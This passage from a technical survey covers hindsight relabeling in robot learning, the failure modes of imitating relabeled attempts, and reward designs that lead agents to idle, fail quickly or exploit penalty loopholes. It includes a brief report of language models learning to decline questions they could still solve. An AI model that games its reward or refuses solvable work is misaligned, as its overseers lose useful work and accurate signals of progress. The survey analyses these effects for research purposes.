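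Yang and colleagues instead keep the original goal and extend the failed attempt to reach it. In one example, a household robot is supposed to wash a pan and put it on the dining table, but it leaves the pan on the coffee machine and the faucet running. A language model adds the missing steps of turning off the faucet, picking up the pan and putting it on the table. Completed attempts like this one then serve as examples in the prompt of the planner, which is also a language model. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the planner succeeded in 25.5% of tasks in familiar settings and 18.8% in unfamiliar ones, relative improvements of 60% and 39% over the previous best method that used few examples. The planner had other new parts, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the completed attempts.

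### When one state satisfies many goals

According to Matthews and colleagues, HER assumes that each goal has a binary reward and that a function maps every state to the one goal it achieves. The second assumption suits positions on a table, but not "wash up the dishes", which many different states satisfy. A single state can also satisfy several goals at once, and the function would then have to pick one, although nothing in the attempt determines which.

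Learning Everything all at Once (LEO) avoids choosing which goals to relabel a step with. Its network outputs values for every goal on a fixed list, and each recorded step updates all of them, as a success for the goals it achieved and as evidence that it did not achieve the rest. In a version of the game Craftax with 512 goals, such as standing next to a tree or owning exactly five pieces of wood, learning about all 512 was only 34% slower than learning about one. Relabeling every step 512 times would have been 264 times slower than LEO.

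On the full game, HER improved its underlying algorithm only slightly, and LEO improved it much more, mainly on hard goals. On a simpler version with 136 goals, HER did better than LEO. LEO was often worse at easy goals, probably because the network must split its capacity among all the goals even when only one is needed. Matthews and colleagues therefore used LEO to teach an ordinary goal-conditioned network, and this combination did best on both versions.

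LEO doesn't need m, but it still needs the goal tests. The designers had to define all 512 goals in terms that the program could check. The method also requires a list short enough for the network to have a separate output for each goal, and no such list exists for the goals people can express in ordinary language.

### Goals as images

If the goal is a picture of the desired result, relabeling becomes very simple, because the robot's camera has already taken a picture of what it achieved. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Act2Goal*, use this to let a robot improve without any reward. After each short sequence of actions, the system stores the resulting image as the goal and trains the policy to reproduce the actions that led to it. (Imitation of this kind has its own drawbacks.)

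The robot had learned to insert a metal workpiece into a hole, and it then practiced putting a drink bottle into a cup holder. Its success rate rose from 30% to 90% during this practice. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared training on all attempts, only successes and only failures. Training on all attempts worked best, but training on failures alone still led to clear improvement. This is good evidence that a failed attempt can teach a skill that helps the robot reach the requested goal, even without a signal that the attempt failed.

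A goal image shows the outcome in detail but not which details matter. A photograph of a mug on a coaster also shows which way the handle points, the light from the window and the position of the arm. The robot can't learn from relabeled images which of these it can ignore, because each image shows only what happened. A person still has to supply the goal image and decide whether the result is close enough.

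### Goals as sentences

Unlike HER, relabeling with sentences requires judging which instruction the robot carried out, because a camera doesn't record that. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text) makes this judgment. The robot policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into actions.

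The method builds on a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, which has the policy attempt the same instruction several times and favors the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all of them fail, none beats the average, so GRPO provides no training signal. The method then picks one failed attempt and gives the vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model either writes an instruction that fits what the robot did or answers "Nothing" if the robot touched nothing. In a second query, it judges every attempt in the group against the new instruction, scoring each 1 for success, 0 for failure or 0.5 for uncertain. The policy then trains on both the original and the relabeled group.

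GRPO is an on-policy algorithm, so the mismatch between old and new instructions needs a correction. The exact correction takes the ratio of each action's probabilities under the two instructions and multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. Over long attempts the product shrinks toward zero, and its median in the experiments was about 2 × 10⁻¹². Xu, Jiang and colleagues use only the ratio for the current step, which had a median of 0.94. This introduces some bias but keeps the training signal usable.

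In simulated tasks with changed instructions, the method needed 6 rounds of training to reach the level where GRPO plateaued after about 30. On a real arm, the initial policy never succeeded at putting a green container in a bowl. After 160 attempts, with a person judging success at the original task, the new method reached 56% and GRPO reached 22%. Each real-world figure comes from a single training run.

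The content of the new instructions was essential. In a simulated task, the robot had to close a microwave. Training on failed attempts relabeled with instructions such as "Put the mug inside the microwave" and "Pull the microwave door ..." raised its success rate from 0% to 94%. When Xu, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among the groups but left the movements and rewards unchanged, success fell to 0%. Random rewards, which also give GRPO something to compare, helped very little.

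This teaches the policy more than HER does, because f_g fixes the meaning of a coordinate goal in advance, whereas a policy that follows sentences has to learn which outcomes the words refer to. The real arm, for example, often grabbed a roll of tape whatever the instruction was. Relabeling those attempts as "pick up the tape" connects the word to the object, and may help the policy learn that "green container" refers to something else. The robot therefore learns something about what people mean, but that information comes from the vision-language model, which learned it from human text and images, and the failed attempt supplies only the video.

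### A spilled cup and an imaginary pour

If a robot is told to put a cup on a coaster but knocks it over, relabeling the attempt with an accurate description makes it a good example of "spill the cup". This need not make the robot spill cups when it receives other instructions. In the microwave task, the initial policy tended to go for the mug, and some relabeled attempts rewarded it for doing so under a different instruction. Yet by the end of training, it never went for the mug when told to close the microwave. This is only one task, but it suggests that a policy can learn to act differently under different instructions. The relabeled example omits the fact that nobody wants the cup spilled, however, which is recorded only in the original entry, where the attempt is still marked as a failure.

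A description can also be true but incomplete. "Move the cup to the left" may fit the same video, but it would teach the robot that spilling is an acceptable way to move a cup. The prompt in the experiments specifies fewer than 20 words and short, generic object names, which makes such omissions likely. A mapping m that records a mug's position but not its tilt has the same problem, except that here a model's output determines what is left out for each video.

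Some descriptions are false. In one attempt, the robot was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the vision-language model relabeled the result as pouring the bottle's contents into the bowl, which Xu, Jiang and colleagues present as a hallucination. If such a label passes the second query, the policy will learn a wrong meaning of "pour", and more practice on similar labels will not correct it. In the researchers' tests, removing any one of the list of objects, the "Nothing" answer or the "unsure" score reduced the benefit of relabeling.

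The second query is a safeguard only if the model can recognize success. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. The models were good at judging which object had moved, but they were close to guessing when success depended on contact, such as whether a part was fully inserted. They also tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous.

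Suppose that one of eight attempts fits a new instruction, and that a model judges successes and failures correctly 77% of the time. On average, it will accept 0.77 real successes and 1.6 false ones, so about two-thirds of the accepted attempts will be wrong. The relabeling experiments probably had a lower share of wrong labels because their tasks mostly involved visible movements of objects. Labels for a task like plugging in a cable would be much less reliable.

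Another safeguard is to give doubtful descriptions less weight. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a simulated robot to follow written directions through buildings. When it strayed from the route, a vision-language model wrote new directions for the path it had taken. The robot then learned to imitate that path, and descriptions that matched the images better received more weight. It still received expert corrections for the original directions. In unfamiliar buildings, the success rate rose from 57.2% to 62.6%. On a second benchmark with much longer directions, it rose by only about one percentage point, probably because long routes are harder to describe accurately.

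Giving every description a weight of 1 reduced success on the first benchmark to 58.6%, and a weight of 0.1 gave 59.1%. Bad descriptions seem to cancel most of the benefit of good ones. But Kim and colleagues report no test of a fixed weight near 0.3, roughly the average their method assigned, so some of the gain may come from the average weight rather than from sorting good descriptions from bad.

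The score also ignores the order of the images from the path when it measures how well the words match them. Directions that mention the right kitchen and staircase in the wrong order could score about as well as correct ones, and a robot that learned from them would learn the wrong route.

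## When does imitating relabeled attempts make a robot worse at its assigned goal?

Hindsight Experience Replay uses relabeled attempts to train a value function. A simpler method, *outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning*, trains the policy to copy the recorded actions whenever someone requests the outcome they led to. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,g')}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s, g')\big]$$

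where g′ is an outcome that the robot reached some time after taking action a in state s.

The method is popular because it leaves out the hardest parts of reinforcement learning. It needs no hand-written reward function or learned value function, and the training code is the same as for ordinary supervised learning. But cloning also discards the original entries that Hindsight Experience Replay keeps, so nothing in the training data shows that the robot missed its assigned goal, and the robot can't learn to avoid such failures.

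### Averaging and reweighting

Copying successes can make a policy worse than it was. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) show this in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* by splitting the method into two steps.

Suppose people request various goals, and the robot collects attempts with a policy β(a | s, g) that already has some skill at each of them. The relabeled data contain the state, the action and the outcome, but no longer the request. As far as the training is concerned, all the actions in state s came from a single policy, which is the average over the requested goals:

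$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_{g} p(g \mid s)\,\beta(a \mid s, g)$$

Here p(g | s) is the probability that the robot was pursuing goal g, given that it was in state s. The second step reweights the actions by how often they led to the outcome:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g) \propto Q(s, a, g)\,\beta(a \mid s)$$

Q(s, a, g) is the probability of reaching g after taking action a in state s, with earlier arrivals weighted more heavily. This formula is Bayes' rule, since cloning estimates how likely each action is to have come before the outcome.

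The reweighting step always produces a policy that reaches g at least as often as the average policy did. But the robot started with β(a | s, g), which may have been much better at g than the average policy, and which now affects the new policy only through its share of the average.

### Two goals and two actions

In a small example of the effect, action 1 leads to outcome 1 with probability 2/3 and to outcome 2 otherwise, while action 2 does the reverse. The robot's policy for each goal picks the better action 90% of the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.633.

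Now the robot makes 300 attempts, half for each goal. On average, 150 of them end in outcome 1:

| Attempts that ended in outcome 1 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at goal 1 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Aimed at goal 2 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| All of them, after relabeling | 100 | 50 | 150 |

A policy that imitates the bottom row picks action 1 two-thirds of the time. Its success rate at goal 1 is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.556, a drop of 12%. If the robot imitates only the top row, which amounts to reweighting the goal's own policy instead of the average, it picks action 1 in 90 of 95 cases and succeeds with probability 0.649. The drop therefore comes entirely from the 55 failed attempts at goal 2, most of which reached goal 1 using the wrong action for it.

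The cloned policy's success rate stays at 0.556 after further rounds with fresh attempts, whereas reweighting the goal's own policy brings its rate steadily closer to 0.667, the best possible. Cloning does worse when the goals are unequally common. If nine out of ten attempts aim at goal 2, the success rate at goal 1 falls from 0.633 to 0.435 after one round and 0.405 after two. It then approaches 0.333, the rate a robot would get by always choosing the wrong action.

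The robot could take the most probable action instead of choosing at random in these proportions, but that would solve only the balanced example, where action 1 still has a two-thirds majority. In the unbalanced example, the most probable action after a single round is wrong.

The example in the paper has one state, two equally common tasks and an action that can take any value along a line. Cloning lowers the return by about 13%. Eysenbach and colleagues use this example to prove that a cloned policy can be worse than both the best policy and the one that collected the data, and that repeating the procedure can make the policy worse each time. The proofs show that the method can fail, but not that it usually does. Because they assume a perfect fit to unlimited data, a larger network or more data would not help.

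### Undoing the average

The proposed correction trains a second network, π_N(a | s), to copy the robot's actions without seeing any goal. This network learns the average policy, and dividing by it cancels the average:

$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s, g) \propto \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_N(a \mid s)}\,\beta(a \mid s, g)$$

In the balanced example, the ratio is 4/3 for action 1 and 2/3 for action 2. Multiplying the original 90:10 split by these ratios gives 18:1, or 94.7% for action 1, as in the top row of the table. The robot still needs no explicit value function, because it can sample several actions from its old policy and choose one with probability proportional to its ratio.

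In multi-step tasks, the other goals still have some influence, because Q is calculated as if the robot follows the average policy after its first action. To prove that the method converges to a near-optimal policy, Eysenbach and colleagues also discard any relabeled attempt that the policy for the new goal would have been much more or less likely to produce. They found this unnecessary in practice.

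The first test of the correction used a problem with three actions and three goals. Repeated cloning found the best policy for one goal but ended up worse than it began on the other two. The corrected version found the best policy for all three. In a simulated navigation task where one goal was nine times as common as the other, only the corrected version learned a near-optimal route to the rare goal.

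On a standard set of simulated tasks, such as pushing a puck and opening a door, the median improvement was 3%. The researchers then made the data less balanced in two ways. The median improvement was 149% when the recorded actions came from a policy that deliberately took an inferior action 95% of the time, and 62% when the goals came from a restricted part of their usual range. The original benchmark may be easy for cloning because its data are close to uniform, while data from a robot in a home or factory probably would not be. On the original tasks, plain cloning also did better when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most probable one, so the shortcut from the previous example is not a dependable fix.

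### When is averaging harmless?

Averaging over goals does harm when different goals require different actions in the same state. It has no effect if the goals take the robot through different states, because p(g | s) is then zero for all goals but one. It can help when the goals require similar actions, since pooling the attempts gives a less noisy estimate of what to do.

A robot arm that starts every attempt from the same resting position will often be in that situation. If the coaster is on the left and the shelf is on the right, the average policy for the first movement mixes left and right. By the time the arm is above the coaster, it was probably heading there on purpose, so the average policy is close to the correct one again. If the outcomes are perfectly distinct, even the first movement is safe. Moving right would never lead to the coaster, so no attempt stored under "coaster"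 would contain a move to the right, and the reweighting step would undo the averaging completely.

A robot that only ever pursues one goal also has nothing to average. Alternating between cloning and collecting new attempts at that goal leads it to the best policy, as long as each update is exact.

People who use the method also have to decide whether to label every outcome, and the better choice depends partly on how many attempts they have. Eysenbach and colleagues trained policies to move far left or far right along a line. They either counted every position except the start as a success for one direction, or counted only the outermost positions and discarded the rest as failures. Discarding attempts hurt when data were scarce, because too few examples remained, but helped when data were plentiful, because the remaining examples were better.

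### Outcomes far in the future

The reweighting step works only if the outcome contains information about the action. Zhou, Dong and Kao prove in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) that a later state can never contain more information about the present action than an earlier one, and usually contains less. For example, a robot that has to put away three objects can do so in up to six orders, all with the same final arrangement, so the arrangement doesn't show which object to pick up first. It also doesn't show mistakes that the robot corrected before the end. In the extreme case, every action is equally likely to lead to the outcome, so Q is the same for all of them and cloning returns the average policy whatever the goal.

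To separate this effect from the ordinary difficulty of reaching distant goals, the researchers had a planner with perfect knowledge of the task give each policy a series of subgoals at test time, always the same short distance away. Cloned policies trained on more distant outcomes still did much worse. Policies trained with reinforcement learning declined less, probably because their value functions supplied information about the goal that the relabeled outcomes did not.

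Zhou and colleagues also measured how strongly small changes in the goal and in the state affected the chosen action. Training on distant outcomes made all the policies less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state, and the goal sensitivity of the cloned policies collapsed. A robot with such a policy mostly does what it usually does in a given place, and people's requests have little effect on its actions.

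This loss of sensitivity seems to cause some of the poor performance. When the researchers trained a policy on distant goals and also made it match how a short-range policy responds to changes in its inputs, success rose significantly across 16 simulated environments.

These findings may help explain why imitation worked so well in *Act2Goal*. Its relabeled outcomes were close, and the robot was practicing a single task, so averaging probably did little harm.

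### Credit for luck

Cloning relabeled attempts can go wrong even with just one goal, because relabeling can make luck look like skill and cloning has no original entries to reduce the distortion. Suppose a robot puts a mug on the coaster either by placing it, which always works, or by tossing it, which works half the time. If it tries both equally often, a third of its successes are tosses. The failed tosses are relabeled "mug on the floor", so the policy learns nothing from them about getting the mug on the coaster. When given that goal, it will toss the mug a third of the time.

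Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate this with a gambling problem in which the requested outcome is a return. One action always earns 1. Another earns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. A third action never earns exactly 1. The data contain each action equally often, so a policy that requests a return of 1 gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

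$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

Cloning can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing the outcome reveals nothing extra about how the world responded to the actions. A return of 1 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble succeeded. The proof of this condition assumes unlimited data, so collecting more would not remove this limit. In an experiment with the puzzle game 2048, going from 5% of the data to all five million recorded steps made no difference to the cloned policy.

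New attempts help more than a longer recording. If the gambler keeps requesting a return of 1 and learns only from its latest attempts, the share of gambles falls from 1/3 to 1/5 and then 1/9, because the safe action succeeds twice as often as the gamble. A robot that learns from a fixed recording can't improve this way because it collects no new attempts.

Paster and colleagues' solution, ESPER, groups attempts by what the agent did, so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help predict chance events. It then labels each attempt with its group's average return instead of its own. In the gambling problem, a winning gamble gets the label −2.5 because the average includes the losing ones. (Advantage conditioning, which some large robot models use, also judges an action against what usually happens.) In a simplified version of 2048, where the aim was to create a tile worth 128, ESPER succeeded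 81% of the time, compared with 57% for cloning on actual returns and 70% for a method that learns a value function. Paster and colleagues tested ESPER only on returns, not on goals such as images, and it needs a reasonably accurate model of how the world behaves.

The problem shrinks as the world becomes more predictable. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) proves that the policies and their success rates change continuously near a fully deterministic environment, so a little randomness should do little harm. Most benchmarks for learning from recorded data are close to deterministic, which helps explain why cloning does well on them. Real robots, however, face slipping objects and imprecise motors. In *GCHR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) added random errors to the actions of a simulated arm pushing an object,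 and the methods that relied only on imitation were highly sensitive to them.

### Bringing back the assigned goal

All of these problems involve information that relabeling removes, and several methods restore some of it. One is to keep a value function that also trains on the original goals. In experiments in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Zhang and Stadie, 2022), a value function trained on relabeled attempts led to better policies than cloning did. Adding cloning to the value function method made the results worse, unless the robot imitated only actions that brought it closer to the goal according to the value function.

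Lei and colleagues combine the two differently. Their method, goal-conditioned hindsight regularization, trains a value function on both original and relabeled goals. It adds a cloning term and a second term that pulls the policy for the assigned goal toward the actions the robot would take for goals it visited along the way:

$$\pi_{\text{prior}}(a \mid s, g) = \mathbb{E}_{g'}\big[\pi'(a \mid s, g')\big]$$

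where π′ is a slightly older copy of the policy. This is another average over goals, much like the one that causes the trouble in plain cloning. Here it is only one influence on the policy, and the value function can counteract it because a missed goal earns no reward.

On a simulated pushing task, this method succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the same underlying algorithm with ordinary hindsight relabeling. On a task with a simulated hand, success rose from 17.6% to 75.5%. Both versions learned from missed goals, so the gain doesn't measure the value of negative information. Most of the gain seems to come from averaging over visited goals, which provides actions the robot has not yet tried for the assigned goal. Averaging can evidently help exploration when something else keeps track of the goal.

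Xu and colleagues train a robot on both original and rewritten instructions. They relabel a group of attempts only when its average reward is low, because the robot already learns the requested behavior from a successful group. They also cap the influence of the relabeled group, which limits the damage from a wrong description.

These methods need someone to define success at the original goal. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) introduces goal-conditioned supervised learning with negative feedback, which tries to avoid that requirement. It trains a network to predict whether an action will lead to a goal, and it uses every attempt twice. For the outcome the robot reached, the training target is 1. For the goal it was pursuing, the target is a learned estimate of how close the final state came to that goal. A clear miss therefore makes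 the robot less likely to repeat those actions the next time it pursues that goal, and the penalty is larger for later actions.

A second network estimates closeness from the robot's own recordings. It learns to treat two states as close if they occur within about five steps of each other in the same attempt, and as far apart otherwise. This helps when straight-line distance is misleading, such as when a wall separates two rooms. But the estimate doesn't measure what people want. A mug at the edge of the table and the same mug on the floor can be a few steps apart, and would then count as close.

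Negative feedback helped a lot on harder tasks. In a simplified pushing task on a table one unit wide, the puck ended an average of 0.078 units from its target with negative feedback, compared with 0.306 for plain cloning. Negative feedback was unnecessary on easy tasks, and plain cloning was more accurate when a simulated arm only had to move its hand to a point. Zhang and colleagues also tested each half of the method alone in navigation around an obstacle. The policy got stuck when it learned only from relabeled successes, but kept improving slowly with only negative feedback. Relabeling mattered most early in training, and the original goals became more important as the policy improved.

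Two further tests address more directly whether the robot learns its assigned goal. In one, the researchers first trained the policy to move right, whatever the goal. Plain cloning never recovered, because relabeling counted every move to the right as a success at reaching somewhere on the right. With negative feedback, the policy came close to its normal performance. In the other test, all the goals were in one of four rooms for 20,000 attempts, then switched to the opposite room without warning. The policy with negative feedback returned to its earlier accuracy, while plain cloning was the least accurate method before and after the switch.

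All these experiments took place in simulation, mostly with simple navigation. The method also can't distinguish between causes of failure. If an attempt fails because of a motor fault or an impossible request, the negative feedback still counts against the robot's actions, even if they were the best ones available.

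## When does punishing failure teach a robot not to try?

When most attempts fail, the surest way for a robot to avoid negative feedback is to stop trying. Whether it learns to do this depends largely on the reward it gets for doing nothing.

### Idle or try

Suppose an arm grasps a mug successfully 40% of the time. A drop scores −10 and a success scores 0, so trying scores 0.6 × (−10) = −6 on average. If the arm waits instead, it loses 1 point per step until the attempt times out after five steps, for a score of −5. A policy that maximizes expected return will therefore never reach for the mug. If timing out also counts as a failure and loses another 10 points, waiting scores −15, and trying becomes the better choice.

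More generally, let p be the probability of success, R the reward for success, F the penalty for failure, c the cost of each step and L the penalty for running out of time. If trying takes n steps and idling lasts T steps, trying is better when

$$pR - (1-p)F - cn > -cT - L$$

Solving for p gives the success rate above which trying pays:

$$p > \frac{F - L - c(T-n)}{R + F}$$

The example ignores the time that a grasp takes, so n is 0. Small changes to the reward move the threshold a long way:

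| Reward design | Trying pays above |
|---|---|
| A drop costs 10, idling costs 5 in total | 50% |
| The same, but a drop costs 50 | 90% |
| The same as the first, but a success earns 10 | 25% |
| The same as the first, but running out of time costs another 10 | Any success rate |
| The same as the first, but idling is free | Never |

The last row describes the floor sensor again. If idling scores 0, a success scores 1 and a failure scores −λ, the robot should try only when its probability of success is above λ/(1 + λ). *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies this rule for language models that can decline to answer a question.

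The formula also leaves out discounting, which shrinks penalties that arrive late. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 10-point penalty after 100 steps counts as 3.7 points at the start. Discounting may partly explain a result in *Sight Over Site* (2025), which trained a robot to inspect targets. The robot often rotated in place until time ran out, even though running out of time carried a penalty. The paper added a further penalty for staying near the same spot for more than three steps.

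### Giving up too early

If practice raises the arm's success rate from 40% to 90%, trying is worth −1, which is better than idling at −5. But to improve that much, the arm has to keep practicing while trying still looks worse than idling. So a robot can end up idle either because idling is the best policy under its reward or because it stopped practicing before trying became the better option.

Andrychowicz and colleagues seem to have run into the second problem in their 2017 experiments with hindsight relabeling. They replaced the binary reward with *shaped* rewards, which depend on how far the object is from its target. Some versions penalized the remaining distance at every step, and others rewarded any reduction in distance. With these rewards, the arm never solved pushing, sliding or picking, with or without relabeling, and in some experiments it learned not to touch the box at all.

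The researchers suggest two reasons for the poor results. A shaped reward differs from the real success condition. It also penalizes moving the box the wrong way, so an arm that can't yet control the box precisely may learn to leave it alone.

Rewarding a robot for reducing the squared distance between a box and its target can teach it to leave the box alone. Suppose the box is 10 cm from its target and a clumsy arm pushes it 5 cm in a random direction. A push straight toward the target lowers the squared distance by 75, but a push straight away raises it by 125. Averaged over all directions, the squared distance rises by 25, so a random push earns −25 on average, while leaving the box untouched earns 0. Under a binary reward that gives −1 whenever the box is off target, both earn −1, so the arm loses nothing by experimenting.

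*Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) provides a more controlled example. A simulated arm had to press a button, and the researchers sharply raised the penalty for collisions. An existing method, which explores by varying individual actions, produced policies that never interacted with the button and had returns near zero. The researchers' own method first searches over whole movements and then uses the best ones as training examples. Under the same high penalties, all of its policies pressed the button, and their returns were much higher. Pressing the button was therefore still the better policy, and the existing method learned to avoid the button because it never found a good way to press it.

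Early failures can also make safe situations look dangerous. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, used a grid game in which an agent had to cross an island without stepping into the water. The agent came to assign low value to every square. It moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the 100-step limit, and it did not reach the goal consistently. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to its observations, it learned the best route under the same penalty. (In offline learning, designers lower the value of unfamiliar actions on purpose, a practice called pessimism.)

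The agent in the island game evidently needed to know where the danger was, and a smaller penalty might not have taught it that. Mani and colleagues therefore train a network to predict how many steps away a failure is and give its output to the policy. In simulated tasks, including one in which a robot hand fails by dropping a pen, agents with this input learned faster and failed less often during training.

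### Letting the robot practice

A simpler remedy is to introduce penalties gradually. The designers in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that their four-legged robot might learn to ignore the reward for walking and stand still, because standing still satisfied several penalty terms at once. They used the reward

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{vel}} - k\,r_{\text{pen}}$$

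where r_vel rewards following the requested speed, r_pen adds up the penalties, and k rises slowly from 0 to 1 during training. The robot first learns to walk in any way it can and then refines its movements. They took this schedule from earlier work by Hwangbo and colleagues, whose *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) trained a larger four-legged robot. A schedule like this can only solve the practice problem. If standing still is the best policy under the full penalties, the robot has every reason to go back to it once k reaches 1.

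Robot navigation training usually ends an attempt at the first collision, which can also deprive the robot of practice. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a simulated robot continue after one collision and ended the attempt at the second. The robot still lost 10 points for each collision, as many as it earned for reaching the goal. In an unfamiliar environment, its success rate rose from 74% to 80%, counting any collision as a failure. It also reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner. But a robot allowed 50 collisions did worse than one stopped at the first.

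In a test on a physical wheeled robot, the policy from the usual training got stuck before a narrow passage, while the new policy drove through it. But two other robots with the usual training drove into obstacles. The extra practice in the new training probably improved skill in tight spaces in general, and caution was only part of the problem.

A robot that faces several tasks can even stop attempting the ones it does well. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −4 and idling earns 0, so trying is better than idling only when the chance of success is above 80%. An arm can lift light mugs 90% of the time and heavy mugs 20% of the time, so trying earns an average of +0.5 with a light mug and −3 with a heavy one. If the policy network has learned a single general tendency to try, failures with heavy mugs will lower it for both. As the arm tries less often, it also has fewer of the successes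 with light mugs that could raise that tendency again.

Che and colleagues prove a version of this for language models. In their experiments, within ten training steps, a model stopped answering questions that it could still solve. Designers usually add a term that pulls a model back toward its original behavior, but as answers become rare, this pull weakens along with the reward's influence. The average reward rises toward zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. A robot policy that outputs motor commands has no single "decline" action, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Still, a rising return is poor evidence that a robot is learning its task if an idle robot's return is zero.

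### Ending an attempt is a hidden reward

When an attempt ends, the robot stops collecting rewards, which amounts to a reward of 0 for every later step. Ending the attempt therefore forfeits points if each later step would have added them, but avoids a loss if each would have subtracted them.

This complicates the obvious fix for idling, which is to penalize each time step. Suppose the task takes 20 steps at 1 point each, and the arm again succeeds 40% of the time. Trying is worth −20 − 6 = −26, and idling for 30 steps is worth −30. If a drop loses 10 points and ends the attempt, dropping the mug immediately is worth about −10, which beats both, so the time penalty discourages idling but rewards failing quickly over trying.

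Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, may have run into this problem with a simulated arm that had to reach targets behind two pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the attempt, and the arm ended up colliding every time. With the values of the final reward, the arm would lose 0.25 points for each step it hovered 20 cm from the target but only 0.2 for a collision, so it would lose less by crashing than by hovering for a single step. Reaching the target earns 5 points, but the arm first has to find a way around the pillars. Hao treats the result as a failure to learn and does not test whether these penalties explain it.

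The clearest demonstration comes from imitation learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that train a *discriminator*, a network that estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert rather than the robot. The robot gets a higher reward when D is higher. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

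One experiment used no demonstrations and replaced the discriminator with one that always gave D = 0.5, so every step earned the same 0.69 points. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose attempt ends when it falls, the policy still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioral cloning achieved with demonstrations. The constant reward contained no information about hopping, but the robot collected more of it by staying up longer.

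The same bias is harmful when a task should end quickly. In one example, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes back to state 1 once before finishing. Even if the discriminator gives no reward for the backward step, this policy collects the reward for the first step twice. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total reward is 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert.

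Kostrikov and colleagues also tested a simulated arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With the always-positive reward, the arm failed to learn at all from 600 human demonstrations. Their solution is to also learn a reward for the state after an attempt ends, so that finishing can earn a reward when the expert would have finished. With this change and a more efficient training algorithm, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

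Some designers use the bias on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system for learning locomotion, adds a constant positive reward at every step to discourage behavior that ends the attempt early. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) deals with a subtler case, in which a safety violation scales down the whole reward in proportion to a probability of termination. If that probability is 0.5, a 2-point penalty for power use shrinks to 1 point, so the robot can reduce the power penalty by breaking the safety rule. The designers therefore make every reward term zero or positive, rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high power use.

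### Penalties that leave the robot active

Large penalties don't always cause idling. After the preliminary runs, Hao let the arm continue after a collision and raised the penalty from 0.2 to 10 points for each step inside a pillar. The arm still reached its target without a collision 90.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% before. It may have kept trying because, under the idle-or-try formula, it would lose 25 points by hovering 20 cm from the target for all 100 steps, but only 10 or 20 points for one or two steps inside a pillar.

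However, the higher penalty did little to teach the arm to keep its distance. When Hao made the pillars wider than in training without changing what the arm observed, safe success fell to 18.0% at the largest width, compared with 9.5% under the original penalty. A collision penalty is the same at every distance outside the pillar, so raising it adds no information about how much clearance people want. A separate penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar kept safe success at 89.4%. It also made the arm slightly too cautious. By the end of training, the arm reached 93.5% of its targets with that penalty and 99.0% without it.

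The effect of a penalty depends as much on what else the reward contains as on the penalty's size. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trained software agents that type commands into a computer. When the reward contained only a penalty for bad actions, task success fell to zero in every run. When agents were also rewarded for completing the task, they committed 0.66 violations per attempt on a benchmark of shell tasks, compared with 3.71 without the penalty, and took about three times as many productive actions. Their success rate was low, at around 10%, with or without the penalty.

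Li and Shi advise against penalizing a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. *X-NavDP* (2026), which trains robots to navigate, seems to ignore this advice by penalizing a robot that moves less than 20 cm in six seconds. But standing still triggers this penalty, so it closes the loophole that Li and Shi are worried about. (It can't ensure that the robot moves in a useful direction, which needs a reward of its own.)

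A robot can also freeze without having been punished. In *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), a model controls a robot by calling software tools, one of which checks whether the task is complete. After supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, the model's most common failure was to keep requesting information after a failed check until it ran out of calls. *RoboHarness-RL* added a penalty for this and capped it at half the reward for success, so that any successful attempt still outranks any failed one.

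### Can failures alone teach a task?

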